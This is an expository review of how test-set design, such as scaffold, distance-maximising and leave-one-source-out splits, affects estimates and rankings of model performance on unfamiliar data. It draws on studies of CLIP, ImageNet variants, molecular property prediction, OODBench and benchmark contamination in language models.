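The effect of a scaffold split also depends on what the model predicts. *When Three-Dimensional Conformer Ensembles Improve Molecular Property Prediction Beyond Two-Dimensional Fingerprints* (2026) compared scaffold splits with random splits for a model that used standard molecular fingerprints, which are lists of the small structures in each molecule. With scaffold splits, the model's error was 83% higher for the energy of dissolving in water and 38% higher for solubility, but only 4% higher for lipophilicity, a measure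 of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The paper suggests that lipophilicity depends mainly on small groups of atoms that also occur on other scaffolds, which would explain the small increase.

### Mathematics problems at increasing distance

Language models have had fewer tests of this kind. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They suspected that ordinary test sets had become too similar to the training data. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.0% after training on the training problems, and the same after training on the test problems themselves. They therefore built test sets at increasing distances:

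1. Compute an embedding for each of 44,785 problems from several benchmarks and group them into three clusters.
2. Train a model on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster.
3. Sort the remaining problems by their cosine distance from the centre of those 2,000 and divide them into five equal groups.
4. Draw 80 problems at random from each group, and compare the model's accuracy on them before and after training.

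The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Distance from the training problems | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second fifth | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third fifth | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth fifth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can harm performance on distant ones, but 80 problems are too few to establish this. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or about 5.6 points. The standard error of a change in accuracy can be smaller, because the model answers the same problems before and after training. If 10 of the 80 answers switched between right and wrong, it would be about 4 points. In the farthest group, the smaller model lost three problems and the larger lost two, which could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues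 ran each model several times, but that doesn't remove the error that comes from which 80 problems they happened to draw.

The downward trend is more convincing than the losses. The gain shrinks at every step for both models, and five unrelated numbers would fall in that order by chance only once in 120 times. But both models answered the same problems, so the second model's trend is not fully independent confirmation of the first's.

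Chen and colleagues drew problems at random from each group without matching them by difficulty or source, and the benchmarks ranged from school word problems to competition mathematics. The most distant group could therefore contain more problems of one difficulty level than the other groups, which could affect its score. In another of their experiments, the 7B model scored 97.5% on the easiest of five levels and 50% on the hardest before any extra training.

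Measuring gains instead of plain accuracy removes part of this problem, since harder problems also lower the score before training. But a model can't gain much on problems that it already solves or that are far too hard for it, so a change in difficulty could shrink the gains by itself. A change in difficulty is less likely to turn gains into losses, but the losses could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the benefits of narrow training decrease with distance, but it does not show that distant problems are harder.

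### How the measure of distance affects the result

Distance can predict difficulty only if the measure reflects the differences that matter for the task. An embedding made to compare sentence meanings, for example, may place two geometry problems close together even if one takes a minute to solve and the other takes a day. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different embedding could have produced different groups.

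Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, compared many measures of similarity on six datasets about how drugs behave in the body, and found that no single measure was best for all six. They preferred measures that could produce splits over a wide range of similarity and for which models did better as similarity rose. With the measure they chose for each dataset, the rank correlation between similarity and performance was 0.94 for acute toxicity, 0.46 for how long a drug stays in the body and 0.13 for how well it passes through an artificial membrane.

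These correlations probably overstate how well distance predicts difficulty, because Fernández-Díaz and colleagues chose the measures partly for their high correlations. They attribute the low correlation for the membrane data to its small size and unequal classes. It has 1,739 positive examples and 295 negative ones, and most of their splits put about two thirds of the negatives in the test set. A model then has few negatives to learn from, which can make the test hard whatever the distance.

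Another drawback of embeddings is that the distances between them tend to become more similar as the embeddings contain more numbers. The squared distance between two embeddings is a sum with one term for each number, and when there are many terms, unusually large and small ones mostly cancel out. If every number varied independently in a bell curve, the standard deviation of the distances between random pairs would be 42% of their average for embeddings of three numbers, but only 2.6% for embeddings of 768 numbers, the length that BERT-base uses. The nearest of 10,000 training items would then be less than 10% closer than the average one.

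Real embeddings show a weaker version of this effect, because their dimensions are correlated and the data varies mainly in fewer directions. Still, when many distances are nearly equal, a little noise or a different network can change which items rank as farthest. Sorting items by distance into five equal-sized groups always produces an order, even if the groups are at almost the same distance.

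Compressing the embeddings to two dimensions spreads out the distances but discards information. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) reports an objection from the chemist Walters that UMAP splits reflect only part of the similarity between molecules. Walters also warns that the clusters often differ greatly in size, which can make scores vary more.

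### Outliers at the far end

The items farthest from everything else in a dataset are often unusual for reasons that have little to do with the task. In a collection of text, they may be half-finished sentences, stray computer code or passages in the wrong language. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are garbled in this way and all are among the 200 most distant. A random test set of 200 would contain about two of them, while a test set of the 200 most distant items would contain all 100. A model could score badly on the distant set even if it handled unusual but meaningful text well.

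Some splitting methods pick isolated items for the test set by design. The algorithm of Fernández-Díaz and colleagues fills the test set with the smallest groups of similar molecules first. Scaffold splits often have a similar effect because they assign the largest groups to training. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), this left a test set of 3,206 molecules with the rarest chemistry in the data, no two of which shared a scaffold.

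But rare items are not always hard. The same paper used simple classifiers to predict properties of molecules from the embeddings of a network that generates them. Moving from a random split to the scaffold split barely changed most scores, and the largest change was a drop of 0.057. Test makers can check for junk among the most distant items by reading a sample of them, or by dropping the most extreme ones and seeing whether the score changes much.

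### Accuracy as a curve over distance

Instead of choosing one distance, researchers can report accuracy at several. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Choose a similarity threshold and link every pair of items above it. Items connected by a chain of links form a group.
2. Keep each group whole when dividing the data, so that no test item is more similar to any training item than the threshold allows. Train a model on the training part and score it on the test part.
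3. Repeat with other thresholds and plot the score against the threshold.

The curve shows whether accuracy falls with distance, and how quickly. It also helps in choosing a model. Suppose model A gets 90% right on inputs similar to its training data and 50% on dissimilar ones, while model B gets 75% and 70%. If 80% of the inputs in use are similar to the training data, A should score 82% and B 74%. If only 20% are, A should score 58% and B 71%. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues calculate such weighted averages from the full curve, using the similarity between the training data and the molecules a user wants to study. They acknowledge that they have no follow-up experiments to confirm these estimates.

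In one of the paper's datasets, on whether a chemical causes mutations, the nearest-neighbours method, which copies the answers of the most similar training molecules, did relatively badly on molecules unlike the training data. It still came second of four methods overall, because most of the known drugs in the intended application were similar to the training data. A single test on distant molecules would have made it look like a poor choice.

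Performance is often hardest to measure at the greatest distances from the training data. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) studied PROTACs, molecules that cause cells to destroy chosen proteins. Starting from random splits, it lowered the maximum similarity allowed between training and test molecules. With a maximum of 0.95, the model ranked an active molecule above an inactive one 89.8% of the time, close to the 90.2% on a random split. With a maximum of 0.50, too few molecules remained to calculate a score. At 50% accuracy, a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 400 test items at each distance, so a curve covering ten distances would need 4,000.

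Accuracy may fall with distance because the more distant items are harder for any model. To separate distance from difficulty, researchers can keep the test items the same and change the training data, as Reif and Schwartz did. Mayilvahanan and colleagues likewise removed the images most similar to the test images from CLIP's training data, and found that high similarity alone could not explain the model's accuracy.

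## Do scores on distant test sets predict performance on new data?

A test can estimate models' performance accurately but rank them wrongly, or the reverse. A hospital that wants to know how many tumours a model will miss needs an accurate estimate of its performance, while a developer choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. If two models score 90% and 85% on a test but 75% and 70% on new data, the test overestimated both by 15 points but ranked them correctly. If they score 76% and 75% on the test but 74% and 77% on new data, the test was within 2 points for both but ranked them in the wrong order.

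Søgaard and colleagues mostly studied the level of scores. On five of seven tasks, distance-maximising splits gave scores closer to those on new samples than random splits did. Random splits did better in a larger experiment that also covered rankings.

### Nineteen languages, four models

Liu and Dorr, in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, studied software that cuts words into meaningful pieces, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s". They used data from 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered, and followed the same procedure for each:

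1. Set aside between 10 and 50% of the words as a "new" sample, either at random or by maximising its distance from the rest.
2. Divide the remaining words into training and test parts in a ratio of nine to one, three times at random and three times by maximising distance.
3. Train four models on each training part, and compare their scores on the test part with their scores on the new sample.

They drew ten new samples of each size. Three of the models were neural networks: an LSTM, a Transformer and a much smaller Transformer. The fourth was a conditional random field (CRF), an older statistical method that labels each letter with its position within a piece. The table shows average F-scores across the languages. Each split has two columns because the two kinds of split produce different training sets, and so different models.

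| New sample | Model | Random split, test part | Random split, new sample | Distance-maximising split, test part | Distance-maximising split, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | CRF | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Random | Small Transformer | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Random | LSTM | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Random | Transformer | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Distant | CRF | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
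| Distant | Small Transformer | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Distant | LSTM | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Distant | Transformer | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

When the new sample was random, random splits estimated performance almost exactly, while distance-maximising splits underestimated it by 0.03 to 0.08. When the new sample was distant, both kinds of split overestimated performance, by 0.15 on average for random splits and 0.09 for distance-maximising ones.

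Random splits predicted scores on random new samples well because of the experimental design. If researchers draw the new sample at random from a pool of words, then draw the test set at random from the remaining words, both are random samples of the same pool and should give the same score. Distance-maximising splits have a similar advantage on distant new samples, because the same procedure produced both. Those splits still overestimated performance, probably because the most unusual words had already gone into the new sample.

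Søgaard and colleagues took their new samples from other books, another news agency or a later date, so these samples were neither random draws from the old pool nor its most extreme part. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Random splits estimate performance correctly if future data comes from the same pool as the training data, and tend to overestimate it otherwise. Distance-maximising splits lower the estimate, but by an amount that depends on how varied the old dataset is, not on how much the future data will differ. Reporting both scores gives a rough range, but true performance can fall outside it, as it did on the distant new samples, where every model scored below both estimates.

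Liu and Dorr also favour random splits because the resulting models did better on the new samples, by 0.01 to 0.02 when these were random and 0.04 to 0.07 when they were distant. This is not surprising, since a distance-maximising split removes unusual words from the training data. But a developer can test on such a split and then retrain the model on all the data. In a regression analysis, random splits had a significant positive effect in 16 of the 19 languages, but the coefficients are hard to interpret. One is 1.90, although an F-score cannot exceed 1, because the coefficient describes the case where all the variables that interact with the type of split are zero.

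Liu and Dorr counted how often the four models ranked in the same order on the test part and the new sample. With random new samples, this happened 91.47% of the time for random splits and 90.26% for distance-maximising splits. With distant new samples, the figures were 78.67% and 75.79%. These advantages for random splits are small, and the models were easy to rank because the CRF usually led by 0.12 or more, and Liu and Dorr treated the two most common rankings as the same because the LSTM and the small Transformer were so close. The experiment is therefore little help in choosing between models of similar quality. It also doesn't support the idea that a distant test is better for ranking models that will be used on distant data.

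An earlier study of speech recognition in five endangered languages (Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux, 2023) found, according to Liu and Dorr, that random splits gave a more comprehensive picture of what a model could do than distance-maximising splits. But the study used only one type of model and no new test samples, so it can't show which split better predicts how well models will score on new data or how they will rank.

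### When an ordinary test already gives the ranking

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested many image models on new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They built these sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with the same image sources and annotator instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet set, known as ImageNetV2, and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set.

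The order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicted the new accuracy from the old one:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A model with 80% on the old images should get 68.6% on the new ones, and a model with 70% should get 57.5%. The gap between the two models grows slightly, from 10 points on the old images to 11.1 on the new ones. If years of competition on the same test images had produced models that did better only on those images, the gap should have shrunk.

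Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to larger changes, such as satellite images from later years. The points lay closest to a straight line when they converted each accuracy to a probit. This is the position on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The line is then

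Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to a probit, and a and b are constants for each pair of test sets. It accounted for 99.6% of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on the satellite images. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such a line, though they don't claim it is the true one. They assume that each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty τ, and the model is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If every old image has difficulty 0, models with skills 2 and 1 score 98% and 84%. If every new image has difficulty 1, they score 84% and 50%. The first model loses 14 points and the second loses 34, but they stay in the same order because an image that is harder for one is also harder for the other. The order can change if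 different images are hard for different models.

Where the linear fit holds, a random split already ranks models mostly correctly, and a more distant test set is useful mainly for estimating how accurate they will be on new data. But even a very good fit doesn't reliably rank models with similar scores. The ImageNetV2 fit covers models with accuracies from 21% to 83% on the original test set, so it can be excellent even when models with similar accuracies change order. The model that ranked first on the original images, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first.

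Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, which tests whether models can detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that got 95% right at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new one. Another was CIFAR-10 with random noise added, where the line explained only 44% of the variation. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training also followed a different line from networks trained on CIFAR-10. A distant test can therefore change the ranking of models trained on different data.

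Their mathematical explanation assumes that nobody used knowledge of the tested models to choose the change in the data. If somebody did, the relation between old and new accuracy can become highly irregular, which fits the scrambled rankings that Phang and colleagues saw after strict filtering. Distance-maximising splits like those Søgaard and colleagues used don't depend on any model's mistakes, so there is less reason to expect them to scramble rankings or to reveal a new ranking.

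### When better scores come with worse scores elsewhere

On some datasets, models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten Camelyon17 networks many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the versions that did slightly better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. The pattern was clearer when they trained sets of classifiers to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of scores.

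They found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five other datasets, this time with standard training methods. On one of the four, Waterbirds, a model that relies more on the background is more accurate on pictures like those in training but less accurate on pictures where the background doesn't match the bird.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of which models those studies compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only the Camelyon17 models trained for ten passes over the data and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. Many researchers also keep only the version of a model that scores highest on familiar data, and so discard versions that might have done better on other data. Researchers therefore learn the most from a test on different data if they run it before discarding any versions.

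In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identify memorised label errors as one reason why higher accuracy on familiar data can go with lower accuracy on new data. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the answer. The relation was negative when half the training labels were subject to random error and the networks had memorised all of them. It was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the networks had noisy labels but did not fit them completely. To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, and those details may change in new data.

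These results complicate a suggestion by Teney and colleagues that the pattern depends on how far the data has shifted. Roughly, they suggest that small shifts give a rising line, larger ones can give no trend or a falling line, and extreme ones make every model fail. In the satellite experiment, the new test images were the same in all three cases, but the relation was positive or negative depending on the labels and the training. A developer therefore can't tell from distance alone whether the ranking will hold.

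### Does one distant test predict another?

A ranking of models from one distant test is useful for other new data only if the models that do well on that test also do well on the other data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked this for two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They fine-tuned each model on a small number of examples from SNLI or MNLI, and repeatedly measured its accuracy on that dataset and on seven others that also involve judging how two sentences are related.

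Scores on two distant tests may rise together because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each distant score from the score on familiar data at the same point in training, then correlated the prediction errors. A positive correlation means that when a model scores higher than predicted on one test, it tends to do so on the other too.

The correlations followed no general pattern. The same pair of tests could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show more consistent results. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. These results are good evidence against treating a score on one distant test set as a measure of general ability to handle unfamiliar text. They are weaker evidence about choosing between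 finished models, because the correlations compare stages of the same training runs. The experiment also covers only one kind of task. The largest models did score highest on most of the tests.

If labels are expensive, a developer might try to rank models on new data without them. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of doing this on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. One method estimates accuracy from how often models agree with each other. Its rank correlation with the models' true accuracy was 0.996 on ImageNetV2, 0.197 on ImageNet-A and −0.637 on Camelyon17. It was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, where the old ranking would have been good enough, but came close to reversing the ranking on Camelyon17, where a new one was needed. Some other methods did better on Camelyon17, but none was reliable across the natural changes in data that the benchmark covers. Developers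 still need labelled examples to find out whether the ranking has changed.

### Leaving out a whole source

Many datasets combine several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or earlier datasets. Researchers can leave one source out of training and test on it, which imitates the arrival of a new source without any new labelling. On this test, the score of the malicious-prompt classifier in *When Benchmarks Lie* fell from 0.997 to 0.912. The paper merges two of its 18 datasets for the test and trains a separate classifier for each one left out.

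Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Another classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Of the 17 datasets, 11 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of those datasets reveals whether the prompt is malicious. That doesn't fully explain the drop, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both kinds.

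The figure of 0.912 is only an estimate of performance in use. It pools predictions from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scores may not be on quite the same scale, and this could lower the result. The final classifier would also train on all the datasets, including the one that each test left out. Most importantly, real users' prompts may resemble the training data more or less closely than the research datasets resemble each other. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points across the six datasets for which the two kinds of test could be compared directly, so the score on one omitted dataset would be a poor guide to the score on another.

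*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to data from ten practical applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues worked with specialists to choose changes that would plausibly occur in use. For example, models have to recognise animals in photographs from new cameras, or rate product reviews by new users. In other datasets, the sources stay the same but their proportions change, and the score is usually for the group on which the model performs worst.

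Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the change between training and test data caused a substantial drop in performance. They left out several realistic changes that did not, including driving scenes from new locations and Yelp reviews by new users. WILDS is therefore useful for studying harmful changes, but its average drop would overstate how much a typical change of source lowers performance.

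Leaving out a natural source has a clear advantage over maximising a computed distance, because it measures something people want to know, such as how well a model will do at another hospital. A distant region of an embedding may not correspond to any change that will occur in practice. But leaving out a source requires records of where each item came from and enough sources to choose from. Camelyon17 has only five hospitals. Testing on tens of thousands of tissue images from one new hospital gives a precise score, but only for that hospital. When sources are few or unlabelled, a distance-maximising split may be the only option.

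Both methods also let developers tune their models to the test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for training models to handle unfamiliar sources is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. The paper reports that ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the specialised methods it tested on seven datasets. If a specialised method beats ordinary training only after its developers have tuned it on the omitted source, it may not do so on a new source.

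New data avoids some of these problems, but how people collect it can greatly change the score. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues asked annotators whether each image showed the intended object, then chose images that annotators had selected about as often as the original ones. Average accuracy on these images was 11.8 points lower than on the original set. When the researchers instead chose the images that annotators selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All the images came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed wrong labels from both versions.

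Most of the original drop may have come from errors in this matching. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note that only about ten annotators had judged each image, so some unclear images got high ratings by luck. The pool of candidates contained more unclear images than ImageNet did, so more of the lucky ones entered the new test set, which is another case of regression to the mean. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 people judge each image, annotators selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, although the two sets were supposed to match. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

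The ranking of models depended much less on these choices, because accuracy on each version of the new test set rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original images. To estimate how accurate a model will be in use, it is better to sample inputs as they arrive, including the blurred and ambiguous ones that a careful dataset builder would normally remove.

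## Measuring distance when a model has been trained on much of the web

Measuring the distance between test and training data was simple for networks trained on ImageNet, because that training set is public and has only about 1.3 million images. Newer models are trained on hundreds of millions of web images or trillions of words, and most leading companies keep this data private. ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings of ImageNet's classes, is far from ImageNet's photographs, but the web contains many drawings. A model trained on the web may therefore do well on this test without handling anything unfamiliar.

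### Near matches in LAION

Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked how close common test sets are to LAION-400M, the web collection behind public versions of CLIP. Using embeddings from an already trained CLIP model, they measured each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set. They also counted the test images that had a near-duplicate in each training set, meaning an image within a very small distance in the same embedding space:

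| Test set | Images | Near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | Near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and so on) | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a ResNet-50) | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

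The drawings are closer to LAION than to ImageNet, while ImageNet's validation photographs are closer to ImageNet. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are about equally far from LAION and ImageNet, so near matches are less likely to explain CLIP's scores on those two sets.

CLIP's accuracy on sketches rose with their similarity to images in LAION. It recognised 35% of the sketches without close matches (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those with duplicates. This correlation doesn't show that the matches helped, because a sketch that resembles nothing on the web may also be badly drawn. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore kept the test images the same and retrained CLIP on different parts of LAION. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed the 50, 100 or 150 million images most similar to the test set than when they removed as many at random. Removing the least similar images did little harm.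 A model trained on only the 100 million images closest to six test sets averaged 50.7% on those sets, and one trained on all of LAION-400M averaged 51.1%.

### Pruning LAION to match ImageNet

These removals were so large that they took out much more than near-copies. To find out how much CLIP owed to its closest matches, Mayilvahanan and colleagues made LAION only as similar to each test image as ImageNet is:

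1. Start with 201 million images, consisting of LAION without its internal duplicates and ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, find its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image. They call the full list of these values the "similarity gap".
3. Remove every LAION image that is more similar to that test image than this value.
4. Train a new CLIP model on what is left.

For example, if the nearest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.55, pruning removes every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.55. The pruned collection then has the same similarity gap as ImageNet.

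| Test set | LAION images removed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| ImageNet validation set | 377,340 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.3 | 23.0 |

Removing the closest matches to the test images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%, a relative drop of 10.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary ImageNet photographs, should get roughly 14% of the sketches right. CLIP had started about 36 points above that level, so the 5.4-point drop removed only 15% of its lead. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data probably matter more than close matches to the test images.

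The pruned collection still had far more images close to the sketches than ImageNet did. The similarity gap depends only on the nearest image, so it doesn't measure how many others are almost as near. After pruning, about 8.9 million LAION images had at least 90% of the maximum similarity allowed for ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 131,000 images in ImageNet. A model trained on 68 times as many fairly close images has an easier task, even if its nearest image is no closer.

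Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that many sketches remained in the training data. The procedure removes a sketch of a dog if it closely resembles a test sketch of a dog, but it may leave sketches of cats, from which CLIP could learn how drawings relate to photographs. They therefore don't claim to have measured performance on a truly unfamiliar style. Doing so would require a classifier that recognises every sketch, and it isn't obvious whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a photographed mug should count as one.

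They also cannot guarantee that they removed all the very similar images, because they measured similarity with a CLIP model. Its similarities had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.93 with those from a larger CLIP model across the six test sets. However, two CLIP models trained on the same collection may fail to detect the same resemblances, so a network trained in a different way would have been a more independent check.

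### Removing a whole style

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues built a classifier to distinguish natural images from renditions (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets, as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. Collages and other mixtures counted as ambiguous.

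They then trained classifiers to apply these labels to all 200 million images, with thresholds strict enough that the "natural" and "rendition" labels were each correct 98% of the time on validation data. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million. The strict thresholds left almost two thirds of the collection unassigned. They also applied the classifiers to the pruned collection from the earlier experiment and found that at least 6.4% of it, or about 12 million images, were renditions. The share before pruning was at least 7.9%, so most of the renditions had survived.

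The next step was to train CLIP on LAION-Natural and on other collections of the same size. The table shows average accuracy in percent, after the removal of images in the wrong style from the test sets:

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
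| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random part of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP classified less than half as many renditions correctly when it was trained without them as when it was trained with them, although it did slightly better on natural images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would make up for the missing renditions. Adding only renditions to the training set restored the score, which suggests that the loss did not come from the ambiguous images that the strict filter had also removed.

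Cleaning the test sets also lowered the score of the model trained on LAION-Natural, from 22.0% on the original rendition sets to 17.8% on the cleaned ones. Several of the original sets contained at least 5% natural images, which are easy for a model trained on photographs.

The paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the earlier conclusion, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. Near-copies of the test images account for little of CLIP's performance on renditions, while other images in the same style account for much of it. CLIP's good performance without near matches therefore doesn't show that it handles unfamiliar styles well. CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given score on the rendition tests. But each added rendition helped far more than an added photograph.

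This method requires a style that people can define and a classifier can recognise. It would be hard to apply to ImageNet-A, whose photographs have nothing obvious in common except that ResNet-50 misclassified them. The method also requires training a new model for each comparison, which took several days on a machine with four or eight graphics processors even for these fairly small models.

### Inferring distance from a drop in accuracy

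Outsiders who want to test GPT-4o or Gemini can't retrain them. *OODBench* uses other models to try to find data that is out-of-distribution for such models. It starts with existing collections of photographs of everyday and street scenes, in which annotators have marked the objects. CLIP and BLIP-2, another model that compares pictures with text, score how well each object's name fits its photograph. An object is a candidate if its score falls below 0.05 or if another object's name fits better. Candidates picked by both models form the hard part of the test, and those picked by only one form the simple part. People then check a sample.

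Most qualifying items are objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual shape. The tested models must say whether the object is in the picture, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o got 92.0% right on ordinary items, 73.4% on simple ones and 65.1% on hard ones. Gemini got 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%.

To show that the items really are unfamiliar, *OODBench* looks at 50 open models whose developers disclose their training data and used COCO, a popular set of annotated photographs. The benchmark uses COCO's validation photographs, whereas the models trained on its training photographs, so comparing images directly would always show no overlap. The researchers therefore applied the same selection rule to the training photographs and got a list of pairs, each made up of a photograph and an object in it. For every pair, they searched the captions, dialogues and other texts that accompanied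 the photograph in a model's training data for the name of the object. The overlap rate is

r = (pairs whose object the training text mentions) / (all pairs)

For 49 of the 50 models, the upper end of the confidence interval for r was at most 5%, and for 27 it was at most 2%. In a statistical test, the selected pairs from the training photographs were distributed much like those in the benchmark.

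A low overlap rate shows that the training text rarely names these objects, but not that the images are unfamiliar, because the models trained on the same photographs used to measure the rate. The search also covers only the text attached to those photographs. If a fork lies half hidden under a napkin and the caption says only "a family having dinner", the pair counts as new, even if the model trained on many other pictures of half-hidden forks. The 50 models also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because many are different sizes of the same model, with InternVL2.5 alone coming in seven sizes.

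For closed models, the only evidence that test data is out-of-distribution is the drop in accuracy. *OODBench* shows that the drops for GPT-4o and Gemini are too large to be due to chance, and compares them with the average drop of two open models, InternVL2-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. GPT-4o's drop differed from that average by 4.7 to 6.1 percentage points, within the tolerance of 7.0 points. *OODBench* concludes that the data affects the closed models as it does the open ones, and so is out-of-distribution for them too.

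Using the benchmark to show that closed models do badly on out-of-distribution data is circular. Its out-of-distribution items are the ones that CLIP and BLIP-2 matched poorly with the right words, and its ordinary items are the ones they matched better. A half-hidden fork would be hard to spot even for a model trained on thousands of them, so the drop in accuracy may only mean that the objects are hard to see. If a future model did equally well on both kinds of item, nobody could tell whether it was better at handling unfamiliar images or had trained on similar ones.

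*OODBench* replies that it defines out-of-distribution data by how the items were built and by the analysis of training data, and that the drop is only a "behavioral fingerprint". This is reasonable for the open models, for which there is at least some separate evidence. There is no such evidence for GPT-4o and Gemini, so their scores are better read as results on objects that are hard for other models to recognise.

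### Paraphrased test questions in training text

Developers of language models usually search their training data for test questions and delete exact or nearly exact copies. This misses questions that ask for the same thing in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. For example, one test question asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this with completely different code.

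Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish all its training data. The search covered a random 1% of the pre-training text and all the data used afterwards to teach the model to follow instructions and solve problems, about 260 gigabytes in total. The researchers computed embeddings for all of it, retrieved the training items most similar to each test question, and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to judge which ones were duplicates. They then used a stronger model to recheck the items judged to be duplicates.

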